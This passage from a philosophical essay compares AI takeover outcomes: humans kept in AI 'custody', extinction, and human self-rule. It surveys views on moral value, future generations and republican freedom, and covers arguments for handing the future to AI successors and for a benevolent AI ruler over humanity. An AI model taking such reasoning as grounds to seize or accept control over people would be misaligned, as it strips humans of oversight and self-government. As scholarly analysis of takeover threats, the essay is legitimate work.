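Christiano separates two questions that people easily confuse. One is whether an AI deserves moral concern, for example because it can suffer. The other is whether it has good preferences, so that people should be glad to see it get what it wants. A conscious AI could deserve kindness and still make terrible use of the galaxies. He worries that developers will be able to build machines that are very good at seeming sympathetic, and that people will hand over the future because refusing feels cruel.

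He also sets a demanding test for a "good successor": an AI he would rather put in charge than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9, far above his average guess of 0.25. If extinction would instead leave a replacement worth 0.75 on average, the minimum rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.975.

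To show that some AI might pass, Christiano imagines simulating the evolution of life until a civilisation appears, then giving that civilisation control of the real world. He does not think the plan is practical, but he argues that the civilisation's members would have come about in much the same way as humans, and that it would be odd if their worth depended on small details such as the size of their planet. The example makes evolved aliens look more promising than an AI that engineers have trained for some task.

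Christiano calls an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operators want. A mind could care about love, discovery and other people's happiness without taking orders from anyone, so an AI could be unaligned in this sense and still have goals people would welcome. The objection that such an AI already shares human values, and that calling it unaligned is therefore misleading, relies on a broader meaning of "aligned".

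A more serious worry is wishful thinking. People like to compare AI to children, who grow up different from their parents but are still worth having. Christiano thinks corporations are just as fair a comparison, and it is far from obvious that an automated PepsiCo spreading through space would create anything worthwhile. He proposes studying which AIs would be good successors as a fallback, while still trying to build an aligned one, which would leave people time to think before they did anything irreversible.

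### Choosing to be replaced

Some writers see the replacement of humans by AI as a goal. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a 2024 commentary, traces the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec and Minsky, who warned in 1970 that machines might keep people as pets.

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that the decent thing would be for humanity to arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial beings, who could live much better lives on the same resources. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant feature that natural minds have, including consciousness, and that leaving out human vices will be fairly easy. He also relies on the principle that people should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations if they can do so by sacrificing comparatively little, even if this changes who comes to exist.

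He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company.

The obvious objection is that nothing can replace the value of humanity. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and should be preserved. Shiller could answer that artificial beings might have all three qualities. He considers a related objection, that humans add to the world's diversity, and replies that designed minds could differ from one another far more than people do. He thinks that if the species still mattered for its own sake, a token number of humans in small communities would probably be enough.

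Those communities would look much like the managed reserve. But Shiller's argument gives little support to a takeover, because he describes successors that humans design to live well and choose to make way for, and a misaligned AI meets neither condition. Even if its civilisation were as good as the one Shiller hopes for, his argument would not justify taking control by force.

The rest of the universe might also contain no conscious minds. Shiller's case depends on people having created artificial minds, but he calls it very reasonable to hold that they could never know whether they had.

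### How the positions change the comparison

The next table puts numbers on these views, assuming that value is proportional to resources. A civilisation that humans direct is worth 1, and a universe without minds is worth 0. The 0.75 for replacements comes from MacAskill's two probabilities, taken as exactly 50% each, with q equal to 1. The −1 is an invented figure for an AI civilisation as bad as a human one would be good.

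| The AI civilisation is | A | Custody minus extinction by AI | Custody minus disaster, if the universe stays empty | Custody minus disaster, if R = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 0 | H | H | H − 0.75 |
| Worth Christiano's guess | 0.25 | H | H + 0.25 | H − 0.5 |
| As good as a human one | 1 | H | H + 1 | H + 0.25 |
| Full of suffering | −1 | H | H − 1 | H − 1.75 |

For a comfortable Earth, H is about 10⁻³⁰ on this scale, so custody and extinction by AI are almost equally good or bad, whatever the AI does elsewhere. How custody compares with extinction by disaster depends almost entirely on A and R. Shiller's ideal successors would have an A above 1, which would make custody better than a future that humans direct.

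The most surprising entry is H − 0.75. A worthless AI civilisation would waste the galaxies and keep out another species or aliens that might have used them well. Custody under such an AI could therefore be much worse than a pandemic that killed everyone, even if the humans in its care were happy. This result assumes that other evolved species are worth a great deal and that machines are worth nothing. Someone who takes Yudkowsky's thesis literally would reject that combination, since aliens would not inherit human morals either. A and R would then both be close to zero, and the comparison would again depend on H.

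If there is a ceiling on the total value of the universe, a thriving AI civilisation might bring the total close to that limit by itself, so that human survival would add almost nothing. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity achieves, a comfortable Earth keeps the high score it had before, and the AI's achievements need a separate score.

### If the AI civilisation contains great suffering

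An AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker minds. If pain were an efficient way to steer them, the AI would have no reason to avoid using it. This would be an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Its likelihood is unclear because nobody knows which kinds of machine could suffer or whether an advanced AI would need such machines.

The people in custody might be comfortable and know nothing about the suffering. It would not make custody worse than extinction by AI, since the same workers would exist in both, but it could easily make custody worse than an empty universe. Suppose A is −1 with probability s and otherwise averages 0.25. The expected value of A is then 0.25(1 − s) − s, which is negative when s exceeds 20%.

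The danger is even greater for people who believe that there is a limit to how good things can be but not to how bad they can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a reason to accept the second part of this view, using a hypothetical future in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. A technology would either painlessly prevent that future or make it ten times as large. It seems plausible that people should use the technology only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%, which implies that ten times as much suffering is ten times as bad.

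Humans could reach about 10²² star systems. If one happy society of 100 billion people is already close to the ceiling on value, filling all those systems with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as that society is good. Human survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that outcome were more than one in 10²², even with humans in charge. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this to show that a ceiling on value can't justify concentrating only on preventing existential catastrophe. The same arithmetic applies to AI custody. Someone who thinks a comfortable Earth keeps 91% of the value humanity could achieve, but sets no limit on how bad suffering can be, would have to prefer an empty universe unless they were almost certain that the AI would not fill other star systems with suffering.

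## Does the answer change if only existing people count?

Nearly all the people who might one day live across the galaxies do not exist yet, and philosophers disagree about whether anything would be lost if they never did. Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that much would be lost. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's profile *Derek Parfit*, he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit argued that the difference between the wars is far greater, because only the second rules out every later generation. Matthew Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, cites an estimate that killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse", measured by the people who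 would never live.

Adding custody to Parfit's series gives a strange result. A war that killed 99% of people would end almost eight billion lives, but the 80 million or so survivors might have descendants who rebuilt and settled other galaxies. A takeover that led to the comfortable Earth would kill nobody but permanently rule out that settlement. Someone who values future lives in proportion to their number should therefore prefer the war, as long as the survivors had a realistic chance of recovering and staying in control. Anyone who finds that preference monstrous has a reason to ask whether possible people should count in the same way as existing people.

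### Two ways to count the unborn

On a total impersonal view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it, so preventing a happy life makes the world worse even though nobody misses out. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so never being born is no loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a utilitarian version of this view, on which people should make one another happy but have no duty to create additional happy people. He concluded that it would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children, even if humanity died out as a result.

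Custody scores much better if only existing people count. On a total view, unborn people make up nearly all the value of a future that humans direct, so the comfortable Earth seems to lose almost as large a share of that value as extinction would. On the other view, the comparison depends only on how long and how well some eight billion people live. An AI could perhaps give them lives as long and as good as they would have had if humans were in charge, and custody would then lose almost none of the value.

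Counting future people can also favour submission. During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red than dead", that is, to live under Soviet rule than to die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that the question was too narrow, above all because it left out the effects of a nuclear war on future generations. Counting those generations makes death look much worse than defeat. Similarly, someone who holds a total view has more reason than Narveson to prefer comfortable custody to extinction, and also to prefer human direction to custody.

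### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what a person-affecting standard implies for the decision to build superintelligence, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

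If launching the AI kills everyone at once with probability x and otherwise succeeds, the launch raises average remaining life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any x below 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without such a breakthrough.

In his general formula, the break-even risk is 1 − (q₀m₁) / (q₁m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life afterwards were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6%. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, with no change in quality, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

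Bostrom's figures can also be used to compare the outcomes for people now alive. The last column of the table discounts future years by 3% a year, his medium value, for people who care less about their distant future. With a constant death rate m and discount rate r, a person's remaining years are worth 1 / (m + r).

| Outcome for people now alive | Average years left | Discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
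| Death by AI | 0 | 0 |
| Custody without life extension | 40 | 18 |
| Human direction without superintelligence | 40 | 18 |
| Custody with life extension | 1,400 | 33 |
| Human direction with life extension | 1,400 | 33 |

If people prefer to run their own affairs, other things being equal, the order from worst to best is death by AI, custody without life extension, custody with life extension, and human direction with the same medicine. Human direction without superintelligence is better than custody without life extension, but custody with life extension would give people 35 times as many years.

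Existing people could still lose almost as much in custody as they would by dying at once. If humans could have had anti-ageing medicine while staying in charge, an AI that withheld it would deprive them of 1,360 of the 1,400 years they stood to gain, or 97%. So on a person-affecting view, custody could rank near the best outcomes or near the worst, depending largely on what the AI does about ageing.

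The answer also depends on the discount rate. At 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as 40, and the break-even risk of death in the simple model falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom's later models include discounting, risk aversion and gradual progress in safety. They often favour a short pause before launch, but seldom a long one.

### Survivors who have lost power

Bostrom defines the probability of doom as the probability that AI causes human extinction, so people who survive under a misaligned AI do not count as doomed, however little say they have. He adds that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be 100%, because such an AI might well not kill everyone.

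Whether that is right depends on the kind of custody. Suppose the AI is certain to be misaligned, spares a fraction s of the population and gives each survivor L more years. The launch raises average remaining life only if s × L is greater than 40. If survivors get 1,400 years each, the AI needs to spare only 3% of people. Without life extension, L is 40, so the launch cannot raise the average even if the AI spares everybody.

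Powerlessness can enter Bostrom's formula only through q₁, the quality of life after the launch. Suppose nobody dies in the takeover and everyone gets the longer life. Custody is then better than never building the AI if a year in custody is worth more than 1/35 of a year now, or about ten days. Few people would trade 40 ordinary years for 1,400 years that were each worth so little to them. With the 3% discount, a year in custody would have to be at least 56% as good as a year now. That threshold is much more believable, and it means even a selfish person should want to know a good deal about life in custody before accepting it.

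A critic of Bostrom's paper raised a different problem in an online discussion. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the probability of doom represent the expected fraction of the population that dies. The critic imagined a deal that certainly kills 97% of people and gives each survivor 1,400 years of life. The average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, so the deal passes the same test as a gamble with a 97% risk of killing everyone. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the deal to the gamble, since the survivors could have descendants. But the critic expected most people to find the deal morally reprehensible, and thought the gamble must then be at least as bad.

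Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers matched. Some people also object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good reasons to treat the deals differently, but the simple model leaves them out and rates both deals at 42 years.

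The objection applies directly to custody. An AI that killed 97% of humanity and kept the other 240 million alive in a managed reserve for 1,400 years each would raise the average remaining life of everyone alive at the takeover. Someone who rejects that result can still think that only existing people count, for example by holding that nobody may kill some people to lengthen the lives of others. But they cannot judge a takeover by adding up years of life.

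The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for leaving out most of what people want. Bostrom counts people's concern for their relatives and friends, but only for those already alive. Häggström also cares about future generations, which the calculation leaves out. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

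His point about preferences weakens the link between person-affecting views and indifference to the far future. If existing people want their descendants to govern themselves, custody frustrates that wish and may be worse for them even if they live 1,400 comfortable years. How much worse depends on how strongly they hold the wish and on whether events after a person's death can make that person's life go worse.

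### What exactly should survive?

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, centres his account on how present people depend on later ones. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal life but everyone else will die soon after they do. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his conclusion that the imminent disappearance of the human race would be a far greater threat to people's ability to value other things than the prospect of their own death is. Someone looking for a cure for cancer or teaching children a language is counting on others to carry on. Extinction would therefore damage the lives of people who saw it coming, even if it killed none of them.

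Custody would allow later generations to exist, so it should spare people much of this despair. But it would protect some activities better than others. Families, friendships, songs and jokes could continue on the comfortable Earth much as before. A medical researcher would have no work to hand on, because the AI would already have finished it, and someone who had spent a lifetime on political reform might see no point in continuing that work. The altered population would be worse still in this respect, since future people might not care about anything people care about now.

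In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) considers two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he favours, is to respond properly to humanity's final value, meaning its value for its own sake. People can cherish a great work of art without wanting more copies of it, and they can likewise want humanity to last without wanting it to be as numerous as possible. Frick points to human capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science, and wants humanity to survive and flourish, not to go on "grimly".

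For someone who agrees with Frick, losing the galaxies matters much less than on a total view. A self-governing Earth might preserve nearly everything on his list, and a comfortable Earth might preserve a good deal of it. His list doesn't include self-direction as a separate item, but people may need some control over their own affairs to use their moral and rational capacities fully. Frick also imagines generations that know nothing of those before them, and thinks that much of what we mean by humanity would then be lost. An AI that cut people off from their history could do similar damage without physically harming anyone.

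Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that the kind of survival people want depends heavily on why they want it. People who want to conserve something valuable that already exists will naturally want descendants who resemble present humans in mind and body. Others may care mainly about the quality of the values that govern the future, and could accept very strange descendants if they had changed for good reasons. Custody does well by the first standard because it preserves the species, but by the second it may hardly count as survival, since human values would govern only what the AI allowed.

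In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and inflict psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, because possible people who never exist cannot reject a principle.

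A peaceful takeover would avoid most of the pain and death, so on this account it would be a much smaller wrong than killing everyone. But it might be a greater wrong than an extinction that everyone freely chose. People living at the time could still object to losing control of their lives. People born into custody later could object too, because they would be real people, unlike the settlers on other planets who never came to exist.

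In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) argue that nothing inherent in contractualism prevents it from giving weight to the interests of possible people. They conclude that both Finneron-Burns and Frick need a further argument for leaving these people out. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, a contractualist may also have to consider everyone who would have lived if humans had stayed in charge.

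In a later paper, *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns asks when humanity would be over while humans were still alive. In one case, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys people's ability to reason. In a third, everyone leads a wretched life. She thinks humanity has ended in all three, because she takes it to consist of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She also thinks it would end if conscious machines replaced people, even if the machines could do everything people can.

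By this definition, a small managed reserve or a population bred for docility could count as the extinction of humanity. The comfortable Earth probably would not, unless its people came to depend so heavily on the AI that they lost their intelligence, a possibility Finneron-Burns mentions. Under her definition, the AI's own civilisation, however impressive, also could not make up for what humans had lost.

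The philosopher Émile P. Torres separates *going* extinct, the process in which people die out, from *being* extinct, the condition that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process can be bad. A violent extinction would be horrific because of the suffering and early deaths, but a voluntary one with neither would not be bad. On further-loss views, the condition is a further loss, for example of future happiness, art or knowledge. Pro-extinctionists think the condition would be better than continued existence, though most of them oppose bringing it about by force. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

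The same distinction is useful for custody, except that people would have to live in custody, whereas nobody is left to suffer from being extinct. An equivalence theorist therefore has to consider the lives people would lead in custody as well as the takeover itself. Even a violent takeover could be much better than a violent extinction if people's lives afterwards were pleasant, and a peaceful takeover could be worse than voluntary extinction if their lives were poor.

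### Later generations would be different people

Once custody had lasted a few generations, person-affecting views would run into the non-identity problem. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands. The same people would plausibly have been born if the technician had checked it, so the failure made them worse off. But a change that affects everyone's daily life also affects who meets whom and when couples conceive, so after a while a different set of people exists.

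An AI takeover would be a change of this kind. A woman born 300 years later into dull but tolerable custody might be glad to be alive. She would never have existed if humans had stayed in charge, so custody has not made her worse off. The same is true of nearly everyone in her generation. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, their dull lives give no reason to regret the takeover.

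Suppose two AIs treat everyone alive at the takeover equally well, but one gives later generations rich and interesting lives while the other gives them lives barely worth having. If the two policies lead to different people being born, the second AI has made nobody worse off, yet almost anyone would say that its custody was worse. This makes it hard to accept that only existing people count. Contractualists may find the judgment easier to explain, because a person might reasonably object to how an AI treats her even if she owes her existence to it.

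Parfit suggested for such cases that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it would be worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. This principle counts against the second AI, and it implies that a dull custody is worse than a thriving future with the same number of people under human direction. It cannot be used to compare custody with extinction, because the number of people who would live differs between the two.

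Many people who see no reason to create happy people still see a strong reason not to create miserable ones. Given this asymmetry, happy generations under AI custody would add nothing to the case for keeping the species alive, while any miserable generation would count against it. A small chance that the AI would one day mistreat people could then outweigh a near certainty of good lives, and gently ending human births would look safer. Mogensen has argued that the asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children. But anyone who accepts the asymmetry needs an argument of this kind before preferring a long custody to a short one.

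### If you are unsure which view is right

If the survivors would live well, custody is better than death by AI on the total view, on Bostrom's count of years and on the positions of Frick and Finneron-Burns. Someone torn between these views can therefore hope that an AI that took over would spare people, without first deciding which people count.

Custody is harder to compare with human direction, because the answer depends on how much weight each view gets. Existing people have at most about 10¹³ years of life at stake, and the total view adds more than 10³⁶ years that possible people might live. If these years are compared directly, even a tiny credence in the total view would decide every question. A fairer compromise gives each view its own scale, with extinction at 0 and a human-directed future with life extension at 1. The comfortable Earth scores about 0 on the total view if value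 is linear. For existing people, it scores close to 1 if they get life extension and don't much mind losing control, and about 0.03 if they get no life extension.

Suppose humans could resist a takeover, but everyone would die if they lost. If custody came with life extension, someone evenly divided between the views should resist only if the chance of winning was above 50%. Without life extension, a 1.5% chance would be enough. Someone who held only the total view should resist at almost any chance of winning.

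Delay is a less desperate choice. According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.8% of the world's population in a year. His model uses a constant annual death rate of 2.5%, about three times as high, so it overstates the immediate loss from waiting. On the total view, a year's delay loses almost nothing. Someone evenly divided between that view and the view that only existing people count should therefore accept the delay if it shifted at least 0.8 percentage points of probability from comfortable, long-lived custody to human direction. Someone with only 20% confidence in the total view should require a shift of about three points. Waiting 40 years would be much harder to justify, because a large share of the people now alive would be dead by then.

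## Can people be free if they live at an AI's discretion?

Whether people in AI custody could be free depends on what freedom is. Someone can arguably be unfree without minding it, and even without anyone interfering with them. Comparing outcomes by adding up years of life would miss this kind of unfreedom, because it counts the loss of control against custody only to the extent that people mind it.

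### Open doors and doorkeepers

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the more familiar answer, that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. He compared options to doors and held that a choice is free only if every door is open, including those the person doesn't want to use. If only the preferred door had to be open, prisoners could free themselves by learning to enjoy prison, and an AI could free the altered population by making them want whatever it had already chosen for them.

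In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican tradition in political thought, agrees with Berlin that freedom requires open doors but thinks it also requires more. Suppose every door is open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will. People then walk through only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit concludes that freedom requires non-domination, meaning that nobody holds this kind of power over a person, however kindly they use it. The republican tradition goes back to ancient Rome, where slaves were considered unfree even if their masters were gentle.

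The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives an example close to the self-governing Earth. An empire rules a colony but mostly ignores it. The colonists revolt and win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. On Berlin's view, they are now less free, which many people find hard to believe. In 1769 Joseph Priestley said of Britain's lightly governed American colonies that a power able to take one penny from them could also take their last.

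Pettit sets three conditions for domination: one agent must be able to interfere with another, to do so arbitrarily, and to affect choices the other could otherwise make. Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary", which here does not mean random or cruel. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, repeats Pettit's example of a drinker who gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet and has him promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. The friend can refuse the drinker a drink without dominating him, because the drinker set the terms. If the friend instead kept the key out of personal concern for the drinker's health, he would dominate him.

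Governments interfere with people all the time. Pettit thinks they avoid dominating their citizens only if those citizens share equally in controlling them. Laws and secure rights must limit officials, people must be able to contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, and voters must be able to replace their rulers. Citizens who lose out under such a system can blame tough luck and need not suspect a hostile ruler. For relations between individuals, Pettit proposes the "eyeball test", under which people are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

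### Why a friendly AI would still be a master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applies this theory to Minsky's remark about pets. He assumes, as many writers on AI risk do, that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. It could therefore interfere with anything people did. Making it friendly would change how it used this ability but not remove it. People could object to its decisions but could not make it give way. They would do as they liked only as long as the AI allowed, so it would dominate them even if it never overruled them.

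Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want, listens to their deliberations and carries out their wishes. He grants that this idea has some merit. But citizens of a free state can also check a government that fails to convince them and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, and it would keep consulting people only because it chose to.

An AI that could never want to harm anyone is a harder case, and Sparrow admits that it pushes republican ideas to their limits. He argues that such an AI would still dominate people if it had the power to harm them. They would be free only if its design made it unable to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would be a genuine agent. Making its motives permanent would also preserve any mistake in its idea of what is good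 for people.

Pettit's theory may be more lenient here than Sparrow suggests. Simpson mentions in a footnote that Pettit accepts some inner checks on power, provided they disable a person as a phobia does. So an AI might not dominate people if it were as unable to hurt them as someone with a phobia of spiders is to touch one, but it still would if it were merely determined to be kind. Sparrow's doubt about whether an AI would be an agent could also weaken his argument, because on Pettit's theory only agents can dominate. A machine that was not an agent would limit people's options more like a climate than a master. But Pettit roughly counts something as an agent if others can talk to it and deal with it to mutual benefit, and an AI capable of running the world would probably qualify.

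Sparrow concludes that an AI's freedom and human freedom are in deep tension. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a similar conflict in how a very capable AI is trained. Training it to be subordinate would greatly reduce its chance of flourishing, if it can flourish at all, while making it virtuous and independent would increase its potential to control people, even if it never tried to make their lives worse.

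The republican theory strangely implies that people on the self-governing Earth would be about as dominated as people in the managed reserve, because in all four versions of custody the AI could interfere with anything at any time. The two differ in how much the AI actually interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives a reason to care about that as well: most people would not want to live in a community that regulated their lives down to the smallest detail, even under rules that nobody could abuse. Anyone who thinks the self-governing Earth is much better than the reserve needs Berlin's idea of freedom as well as Pettit's to explain why.

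### Do people have this freedom now?

Simpson argues that nobody has ever been free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower the slave, although none could do it alone. All three are benevolent, so nobody interferes, but the slave still depends on their goodwill. Everyone in society is in much the same position, because some group of others could always join forces against them. The state can protect them, but it is safe only if the people are strong enough to resist it, and a people that strong could also overpower any one of its members.

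If Simpson is right, custody can't take away republican freedom, because people never had it. They would still become much more dependent. People who attack as a group have to find one another and agree on a plan, and their victim can look for allies. A superintelligence would need nobody's agreement, and people in custody would have no other power to turn to. Simpson concludes that freedom always rests partly on the virtue of fellow citizens. Relying on an AI's goodwill then seems less shameful, but citizens rely on each other, whereas a superintelligence would not need anything from people.

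### Would the argument also condemn God?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. Luck imagines a God at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as any friendly AI, who may never intervene in the world. God's goodness gives people no control over God. God might consult them, but they could not remove God from power or meet God as equals. If people should want nothing to exist that dominates them, they should want there to be no God. Luck thinks many people would reject this conclusion, including some who do not believe in God.

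Luck avoids the problem by denying that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which new technology makes humanity so decadent and fearful that it sets out to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation that might threaten its comfort. If humanity's friendly AI can't act against human interests, the plan succeeds, but if it can, it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI in it dominates people.

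Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as possible while leaving room for a ruler that interferes only when this is right. Such a ruler would treat lost freedom as a real harm. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but would not step in over a scolding that was slightly too harsh. Luck draws support from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

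The comparison with God seems to hold for domination, which depends only on power, but it gives weaker support for accepting custody. Luck's God is good by definition, but people would have to find out whether an AI was good, and a mistake could be permanent. The builders of a superintelligence would also be imposing a ruler on everyone else, whereas nobody decides whether God exists.

Luck's story about aliens also supports giving an AI less power than custody would. It shows that someone should be able to stop humans from committing atrocities, which does not require power over how people vote or raise their families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry argues that a parent's relationship with a child can be valuable as a whole even if the unchecked power in it is a drawback, and that laws on children's rights improved family life by reducing that power. Parents' power also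 ends when children grow up, while custody is meant to last. Luck does not claim that adults are like children, and he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

### Who could judge the ruler?

People would need some way to tell whether an AI was the right kind of ruler. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) doubts they could. Rost examines an arrangement much milder than custody, in which a superintelligence has a limited task, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Humans can suspend or dissolve its role and must renew it periodically, and the AI tries to do its job. Even so, the arrangement has structural failures on four of Rost's six tests of good government.

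Better institutions might fix two of these failures, the tendency of the AI's task to expand and the danger of depending on a single system. Rost thinks the other two, in legitimacy and non-domination, require new political theory. People can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is bad. Legislators can judge a central bank by comparing inflation with the bank's target, and they can change its instructions. But a superintelligence might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access to its workings, and a legal right to switch it off would mean little if it could prevent anyone from using that right.

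One reply is that people don't need to follow an expert's reasoning if they can check the results. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost calls this the most promising defence of rule by AI. But a superintelligence could shape the measures people use to judge it, and its changes to the world might make it impossible to know how things would have gone without it. Rost adds that several AI systems with different goals might check one another, which could reduce the domination. But humans would then depend on a balance of power among machines.

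### Three separate complaints

Critics of custody often treat the domination of individuals, the loss of collective self-government, and the loss of dignity or standing as one problem, but each can occur without the others. A wife whose husband has legal power over her is dominated even if her country governs itself. A colony has lost self-government even if its courts protect all colonists from one another. A custom that makes members of one group step aside for another lowers their standing even if they have the same voting rights and legal protection as everyone else.

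Recent work on AI has mostly been about self-government. Bales calls its loss disenfranchisement, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses the same word for what a takeover would do to all humans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could keep their formal authority after losing all real influence, so parliaments and elections might continue without having any effect. One way this might happen, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is that AI systems that draft and interpret laws make them easy for machines to process but hard for people to understand.

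It is less clear how much each person would lose. One reader, commenting on a Forethought essay about handing power to virtuous AIs, argued that most people already have no real political power but still have some control over their own lives, and that they might have more control under a benevolent emperor than they do now. A single vote in a country of 100 million people almost never changes anything, so a voter who cared only about personal influence would hardly notice losing it.

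How serious the loss is depends partly on why self-government matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes civic humanists, who see taking part in politics as a component of a good life, from republicans such as Pettit, who value it mainly as protection against domination. Civic humanists would count custody as a loss even if the AI could guarantee never to interfere, while Pettit would object mainly that it left people defenceless. Communities may also have a claim to run their own affairs even if an outsider would do it better. Rost finds this idea in the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that the lowest level of government able to handle a matter should handle it. The self-governing Earth would meet much of that claim, though humans would still have no say over the limits the AI set on them.

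### Dignity and equal standing

Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of dignity in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He argued that persons have dignity because they can reason and choose their own ends, so unlike things with a price, they cannot be replaced by something of equal value. Others must therefore never treat them merely as means. In an essay of 1793, Kant called a paternal government, which treats its subjects as children unable to judge what is good for them, the greatest despotism imaginable. A Kantian can therefore object even to an AI that is certain to stay kind, because it puts its own judgment of people's good in place of theirs.

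On Kant's account, though, people have dignity because of what they are, so an AI could violate their dignity without destroying it. The altered population might be an exception if the AI had removed their ability to reason and choose. Extinction would leave nobody with dignity. Kant also condemned suicide as an escape from misery, because he thought people who kill themselves use their own humanity as a mere means. His view therefore supports a strong complaint against custody but gives little reason to prefer extinction.

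Relational egalitarians care more about how people stand towards one another than about how much each person has. Pettit counts his own theory as relationally egalitarian, and the eyeball test shows why, since rich and poor citizens can pass it as long as neither is at the other's mercy. Rost cites a related demand by the political philosopher Thomas Christiano that institutions treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. People governed by a superintelligence might be unable to tell whether it was treating them as equals, even if it was.

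Relational equality also provides an argument for custody. Pettit's modern examples of domination include employers who can fire workers at will and husbands with legal power over their wives, and he thinks poverty exposes people to such masters. An AI that gave everyone a secure living and enforced equal rights could free people from domination by one another. They could then look each other in the eye, though all would be subject to the same ruler. Someone who cares mainly about standing among humans might even prefer the comfortable Earth to the present world, but someone who objects to having any superior would not. That objection seems to apply to Luck's God as well.

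### Is unfreedom as bad as death?

Sparrow calls the arrival of superintelligence disastrous for human freedom and wants people to reconsider whether to research AI at all. To make that case, he only has to show that custody is much worse than a future without superintelligence. He does not argue that custody is as bad as extinction, and he says that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets.

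A simple model shows what is missing. Let f be the value that freedom adds to a life and w the value of everything else in it, such as friendship, pleasure and knowledge. A free life is worth w + f, a life in custody is worth w, and death is worth 0. Custody then loses a fraction

f / (w + f)

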